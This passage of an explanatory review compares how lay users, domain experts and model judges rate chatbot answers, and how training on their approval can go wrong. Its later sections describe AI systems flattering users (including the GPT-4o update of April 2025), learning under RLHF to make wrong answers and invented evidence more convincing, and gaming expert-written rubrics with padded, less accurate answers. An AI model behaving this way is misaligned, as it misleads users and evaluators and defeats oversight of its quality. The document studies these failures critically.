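The model's criterion for weight loss sounds much like the dietitian's, but applying it requires knowing which diets are harmful. The dietitian's criterion names keto, so any rater can check a reply for it. Experts who write criteria this specific pass some of their knowledge on to raters who lack it, and that costs far less than having the experts read every reply.

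Szymanski and colleagues also counted the criteria on each theme. Over both rounds, dietitians averaged 3.2 criteria about the safety of a diet, and lay users wrote none. Teachers averaged 5.2 criteria about whether the mathematics was correct, compared with 0.8 for lay users and 15 for the models. The lay users probably took correct algebra for granted, since people who ask a tutor for help don't expect to check the tutor's work. Dietitians also wanted the chatbot to ask the user questions, such as about past diets. Lay users hardly mentioned this, and it never appeared in the models' nutrition criteria.

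Lay users thought about presentation from the start. Before seeing any replies about nutrition, they averaged 1.8 criteria on layout, while the dietitians had none. The researchers conclude that lay users also put more emphasis on whether a reply is understandable. That holds in mathematics, but in nutrition the dietitians overtook them after reading the replies, averaging 4.2 criteria on this theme in the second round compared with the lay users' 1.8. The dietitians evidently cared about plain language but only thought to ask for it after seeing replies that lacked it.

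Reading the replies also prompted people to write criteria about what was missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply recommended them. The models mostly turned what the replies already contained into criteria, and sometimes contradicted the professionals. One model's criteria required the reply to explain the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out. Another's required the next steps of an equation to be spelled out, whereas a teacher wanted the chatbot to stop after the first step so the student could try the next.

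These averages come from only five people per group in each field. The models received only a plain instruction, and better prompting might have produced more specific criteria. Nobody tested whether any group's criteria lead to better ratings.

### Planted errors

People may not catch everything their criteria cover, so researchers can plant errors in replies and see whether the scores fall. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Each version was about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, and others contained factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar.

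The study had 377 Mechanical Turk workers compare the answers in pairs and 20 "experts" judge a sample of 200 pairs. The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the topics, and the researchers had removed questions that needed special knowledge.

The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. If one answer is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a tie as half a win.

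| Version of the answer | Crowd | Degree-holders | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones. At that gap, the crowd would choose the wrong answer about 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the degree-holders.

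The errors were easy to notice. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who read it could see the problem without training. Crowd workers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, much less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers. The degree-holders took about two minutes per pair. The gap between the groups may therefore have more to do with how carefully they read than with what they knew.

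Wu and Aji conclude that judges penalise factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar. Their figures only partly support this. The crowd's ratings for major errors and for bad grammar differ by just ten points, and the degree-holders much preferred bad grammar to major errors. Also, a long wrong answer and a short correct one differ in both length and accuracy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. At equal length, the crowd did prefer correct answers to ones with major errors, with an expected win rate of 59% when both were long and 55% when both were short. These preferences are weak, and the ratings are noisy. The crowd even rated short answers with one minor error above short correct ones.

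The researchers then had people rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This hardly helped the crowd, whose accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with major errors. The degree-holders' ratings were 1040 and 787. In one heading, the researchers tell readers to stop using crowd annotators, but a less drastic remedy would be to have raters look up each claim, as LaMDA's groundedness raters had to.

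### Errors that lay readers cannot see

Lay people can read a medical answer carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

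They then chose 30 answers of each kind and 30 by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| Lay readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
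| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were roughly as willing to follow them. In a separate experiment, lay people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer and were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

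Lay readers scored the accurate GPT-3 answers above the less accurate ones on all five judgements, so their ratings may contain some information about accuracy. But the gaps are too small to rely on when deciding whether to follow a particular answer.

Clear writing probably explains part of GPT-3's advantage over the doctors. One doctor's advice on taping fingers for American football is full of typing errors and hard to follow. The low score for doctors may therefore be a fair judgement of how they wrote. It doesn't show that readers preferred worse medical advice, because the researchers had not selected the doctors' answers for accuracy.

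Not every answer labelled "low accuracy" was wrong, because an answer received the label even if three physicians marked its accuracy as "maybe" and the fourth as "yes". The physicians also appear to have known that a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers significantly below the doctors' on accuracy, strength and completeness, while a different group who didn't know found no significant difference. Each group had few physicians, so the contrast may partly reflect who was in them. Even so, some of the answers that lay readers "over-trusted" may have been acceptable.

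### One consultation, two sets of questions

Lay people in both studies had to judge accuracy without a good way to check it. In trials of AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, each group of raters answered questions better suited to what that group could observe.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios. Each patient consulted the AI system AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. According to an earlier version, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the actors did not know which was which, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human. The actors rated the consultation from the patient's side. Specialist physicians also assessed the questions asked, the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

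The actors rated AMIE above the physicians on 25 of 26 aspects, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. This agreement does not make either group redundant. When the researchers had AMIE diagnose patients from the physicians' conversations, it was about as accurate as it had been with its own, and more accurate than the physicians. By this test, which was scored automatically, AMIE was no better than the physicians at drawing out information, and its lead in diagnosis came from how it interpreted what patients said. The actors took part only in the conversation, so they could not directly see this advantage.

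*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a later trial that used images and documents, also matched raters to cases, so dermatologists judged the dermatology scenarios. Three specialists rated each of its 210 consultations.

Text chat was unfamiliar to the physicians and may have made them seem less attentive than they would in person. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports actors' ratings of physicians on video, AMIE on video, and AMIE by text, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

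| Actors' rating | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Put the patient at ease | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Listened | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Assessed the condition | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

On video, AMIE and the physicians scored about the same on the first three items. AMIE scored higher only on assessing the condition, which the actors rated by impression, without checking the diagnosis. AMIE's text version scored significantly lower than its video version on putting patients at ease. Ratings of manner therefore depend partly on the medium, and some of AMIE's lead in the first trial may have come from the physicians' discomfort with typing.

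Actors also have no illness to worry about. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 real patients who had urgent appointments at a clinic in Boston. The patients rated the quality of conversations they had taken part in, and a panel of physicians rated them as outside observers. A physician reading the transcript may admire a thorough series of questions that the patient may have found tedious to answer.

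Neither group could tell from a chat alone whether AMIE's suggestions were correct. Three physicians therefore reviewed the patients' records eight weeks after their appointments. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases and at the top in 55. This check partly depended on professional opinion, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis.

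Physicians also compared treatment plans without knowing whether AMIE or the patient's own clinician had written them. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The patients had not seen AMIE's plans, so their satisfaction could not reflect these weaknesses.

### What caregivers wanted from an answer

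Experts can also overlook what matters to users. Many checklists for medical chatbots come from interviews with clinicians or from earlier papers, and few researchers have tested them with users.

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) surveyed 191 American caregivers of children through Prolific. Each caregiver read two GPT-4o answers, in different styles, to each of three questions about common childhood infections. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities taken from existing checklists and on their overall satisfaction, producing 1,146 evaluations.

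Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said how important each quality was. More than 80% rated accuracy and credibility as highly or very highly important, and nearly half gave empathy low or very low importance. The researchers then estimated how strongly each rating was associated with overall satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same.

| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
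|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

An odds ratio of 2.53 means that one extra point for usefulness was associated with 2.53 times the odds of a higher satisfaction score. For a caregiver with an even chance of rating satisfaction at least 4, the chance would rise to about 72%. An extra point for comprehensiveness, the range of topics an answer covered, made no clear difference.

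The caregivers' comments help explain this. In 415 negative comments, caregivers complained most often that answers were too long (120), but almost as often that they had too little detail (116). Those who wanted more detail usually wanted specifics, such as which symptoms to watch for, when to seek help, the reason for the advice or its source. A clinician who awards a point for every relevant topic could prefer an answer that is too long to use while looking after a sick child.

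The caregivers also disagreed about disclaimers. Many welcomed a reminder to consult a professional when an answer concerned doses or serious symptoms, but some found it patronising when attached to basic facts. A rule that always rewards disclaimers, such as the one psychiatrist C applied, would not fit those preferences, and neither would a rule that ignores disclaimers. Caregivers disagreed about warmth as well. Some found it reassuring, but 18 rejected any show of empathy from a machine, and a few of those 18 said it made them doubt the information.

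The survey shows that clinicians' idea of a complete answer is a poor guide to whether an answer will satisfy a caregiver. It doesn't show that accuracy matters less than usefulness, because "accuracy" here means how correct an answer seemed to the caregiver, and no clinician rated the answers. The researchers had also dropped qualities that require medical knowledge to judge, including potential harm. The confidence intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap, so their order is uncertain. Comprehensiveness may have had little effect partly because it is similar to thoroughness, which was already in the calculation.

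### Legal advice and literary prose

As in medicine, clients often can't judge the legal advice they pay for. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 lay people, who read legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart better than chance, so the preference can't be explained simply by the texts being indistinguishable. But willingness to act measures how persuasive the advice was, and a lawyer, or sometimes a court, would have to judge whether it was sound.

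In fiction, by contrast, readers are the intended audience and no fact settles which passage is better. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained writers and language models imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages, not dialogue. 159 expert and lay readers then chose between passages without knowing who had written them.

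When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages, and lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The training removed habits typical of AI writing, such as frequent clichés. The experts seem to have been more sensitive to those habits than lay readers, much as playwrights objected to characters who announce their feelings. The experts stopped preferring human writing once the habits were gone, so they were apparently judging the text and not favouring their own profession.

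### A kind reply with the wrong dose

In an invented exchange, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis tells a chatbot that she has a new prescription for methotrexate, is frightened of the side effects and can't remember how to take it. The chatbot replies that it is natural to be nervous about a new medicine and that many people do well on this one. It tells her to take 10 mg every morning with food and to call her clinic if she feels unwell.

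People take methotrexate for arthritis once a week. A patient who follows a reply telling her to take 10 mg every day will take 70 mg in a week instead of 10, an overdose that can kill.

A lay reader can fairly say that the reply is kind and easy to follow, and that it answers the question. If they also rate its accuracy, a 5 means only that nothing looked wrong to them. They could find the error if they had a search tool and instructions to check the dose, but their score would then depend on the source they consulted.

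A physician should spot the dose at once and can judge how dangerous it is. They would also notice what the reply leaves out, such as the symptoms that should send her to a doctor right away. But they would have to guess whether the reply calmed her and whether she would read a longer one to the end.

A patient knows whether she feels calmer and what she now plans to do. She also knows what she meant to ask about, which her chart may get wrong. Two people had to leave the trial by Brodeur and colleagues because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their charts. Patients can also catch some factual errors. In the same trial, AMIE described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. A supervising physician corrected the error, but the patient was also well placed to notice it.

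If the woman has the box in front of her, she may see that the label says "once a week" and be the first to catch the error. If she doesn't have it, she might give the reply top marks, because she would rate it minutes after the chat and the overdose could take days to make her ill.

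## What happens when a system is trained on one group's approval?

If the woman with the methotrexate prescription gives that reply top marks, and the developer trains the chatbot on users' marks, the chatbot will produce more replies like it. A few misplaced marks shift a test average only slightly, but they can do much more damage in training, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever earns high marks, including features unrelated to quality.

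### How selection widens a small gap

Suppose raters' scores have two ingredients:

score = quality + surface appeal

Appeal might be a warm tone or a confident manner. If the score is the sum of quality and appeal, and the two vary independently across a chatbot's possible replies, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the score correlates with quality at about 0.71. It therefore looks like a decent measure of quality.

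Now the chatbot writes 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, much as LaMDA ranked its candidates by predicted votes. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, so the chosen reply's score averages about 2.5. Quality and appeal contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that average, or 1.25.

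An expert who counts such appeal as a fault, with the same weight as quality, would score replies by quality minus appeal. That expert would see no improvement, because the gains in quality and appeal cancel out (1.25 − 1.25 = 0).

| Candidates per reply | Gain in raters' score | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal | Gain in expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
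| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |

Without selection, the raters and the expert give the chatbot the same average score. The harder the developer selects, the further apart the two averages get, although nobody's standards have changed. Training can also repeat this selection. If the winning replies became the new average and replies still varied as much as before, another round would raise appeal by another 1.25.

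Quality rises in this example, but selecting on quality alone would have raised it more, by 1.77. The result depends on whether quality or appeal varies more among the candidates. If appeal had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 16 would gain only 0.79 in quality and 3.16 in appeal, and the expert would see the chatbot get much worse. If all the candidates were equally good, selection could raise only appeal.

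Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't, has caused particular trouble. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which people's preferences bias the training reward towards sycophantic responses, which then changes the model's behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw this happen with real users after it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

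OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which they did not explicitly flag. No test required for release measured sycophancy either.

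OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this mistake. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on such votes. If users tend to reward agreement, the same bias would affect both the training and the test.

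The episode doesn't clearly show that experts judged better than users. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines well, so they were closer to trained annotators than to domain experts such as psychologists. Their concern was vague, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. User feedback after the release also helped the company recognise the problem within two days.

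In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second, it also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the event, so they don't show how well the new process worked.

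### When users rate flattery highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how such replies affect people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

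Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chats, those whose chatbot had endorsed their actions felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again.

Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so we can conclude that the chatbots changed people's judgement. But nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so we can't tell which group ended up closer to the truth. The imagined disputes had an outside standard, although it was itself a crowd's verdict.

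The experiments also had no neutral reply, because pilot participants often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism more than their enjoyment of flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot, which helps separate these two reactions. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and first tested how often each version ended with a correct answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

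| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be supportive and mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions. The accuracy-first version received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than every other version. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In another study, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A model judge graded the final emails, and there was no detectable difference in quality between versions.

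The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have objected to how it expressed disagreement. They also weren't rating the answers that Naveed and Fain had checked for accuracy. The results show that the version whose accuracy held up best under pressure was the least popular, but they don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

Strong flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies about personal and work conflicts. They rated neutral or affirming replies higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. They also did not find the most flattering replies the warmest.

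In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions on topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, compared with no chat, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

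Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than no chat did. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which counts against the idea that users always want more flattery. The results also show that a biased adviser can be better than none if it still mentions things the user hadn't considered.

The comparison can give a different result when people have another source of evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had to discover a rule behind number sequences. Of those who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted it. The chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm the user's guess. Its examples could mislead even if they were all correct, because they never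 gave the user a reason to doubt that guess.

Results on political opinions are also mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* covers three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, but more explicitly sycophantic or challenging ones sometimes did.

Together, these experiments suggest that training on users' approval is more likely to produce mild sycophancy than constant praise. People notice and dislike heavy flattery, but a one-sided choice of arguments is harder to spot, so raters have less reason to penalise it.

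Long-term satisfaction, OpenAI's proposed remedy, may not capture all the harms, because users could remain very satisfied with a chatbot while becoming less satisfied with their interactions with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI designed to affirm users' views with a neutral one and reports that the effect in its title develops over time.

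### Wrong answers that became more convincing

People who rate a chat about their own conflict have a reason to like replies that agree with them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval also misleads evaluators who are paid to find the right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

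The researchers worked with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, one reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way.

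The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes for each question and could read the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
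|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were correct barely more often than before. In the first row's setting, evaluators then misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

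Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious flaws. During training, the software cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward answers that sounded right but couldn't check whether they were correct. In the terms of the earlier example, the reward contained almost no information about quality, so selection could act on little except appeal.

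Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

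*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. People do face that situation, but it is more extreme than the one in the study, where the evaluators had the passage in front of them.

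Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations and tested only one of the three settings. They found fewer problems with the programming experiment, and would be somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of its effect. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this result.

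*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a separate experiment, RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also select for approval without training on it, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this. They combined data on two million comparisons and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the lead-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they rejected.

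Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can raise a score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 identical versions each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Further testing would remove that advantage, but not one that came from a style voters liked.

Companies could also learn from the votes and prompts they received. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts. Some of that gain may be real improvement at the kinds of tasks people bring to the site, but the test can't show whether the model also got better at other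 tasks.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than rival models. They raised this with the site's organisers in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, but they would still allow private testing because they consider it useful for models in development.

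### Would expert approval be safer?

Training on experts' ratings should prevent some of these failures. A physician would mark down the daily dose of methotrexate, so training on physicians' ratings would not reward a chatbot for repeating it. But experts' scores also reflect things other than quality, and training on them selects for those things too.

Training on experts' average scores also gives more influence to those who use more of the scale. Suppose three psychiatrists rate a chatbot's reply 4, 4 and 2. When the chatbot adds a reminder that it isn't a professional, the first still gives it a 4, the second finds it colder and gives it a 3, and the third gives it a 5. One psychiatrist prefers each version and one has no preference, but the average rises from 3.3 to 4 because the third psychiatrist's score rose by three points and the second's fell by only one. Training would therefore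 favour the reminder.

Many developers instead have experts write a rubric and use a model judge to apply it. The rubric is a fixed target, and the chatbot may learn to score well on it without giving better answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions to see whether this happens. They compared a weak model judge with a stronger one and checked both against a panel of three leading models. When the weak judge graded the medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. The weak judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between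 15% and 21%.

The second problem was the rubric, and a better judge did not solve it. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the change in quality after training, as scored by the panel without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7.

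| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. A reply that mentions the weekly schedule in one sentence and recommends a daily dose in the next would still meet a criterion such as "states that methotrexate is taken weekly". Adding material can earn more points even if some of it is wrong, and the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more incorrect claims. Parents and other caregivers might also dislike the longer answers, since many complained about length in the survey by Huang and colleagues.

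An automated system wrote the rubrics used for training, so this is not direct evidence of a model exploiting experts' criteria. But physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance there, with 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should contain. On HealthBench's questions, too, judges with the rubric favoured the trained model and judges without it favoured the original. This suggests that physicians' rubrics share the weakness, although the model had not trained on them.

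The panel of models is another reason for caution. When judging whether an answer met a criterion, its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. But no physicians compared whole answers, so the models may have marked long answers down more than physicians would.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that models exploited rubrics in practice, and recommends leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step of training. This should make it harder for a model to rely on a few easy criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list.

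Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse while the total rubric score rose, partly because the rubric had more criteria for some aspects than for others. They compared replies with one another on each aspect separately, which made the improvement more stable. To find aspects missing from the rubric, they used a signal of which replies were preferred overall. If that signal comes from people who like flattery, it could bring back flattery along with the missing aspects.
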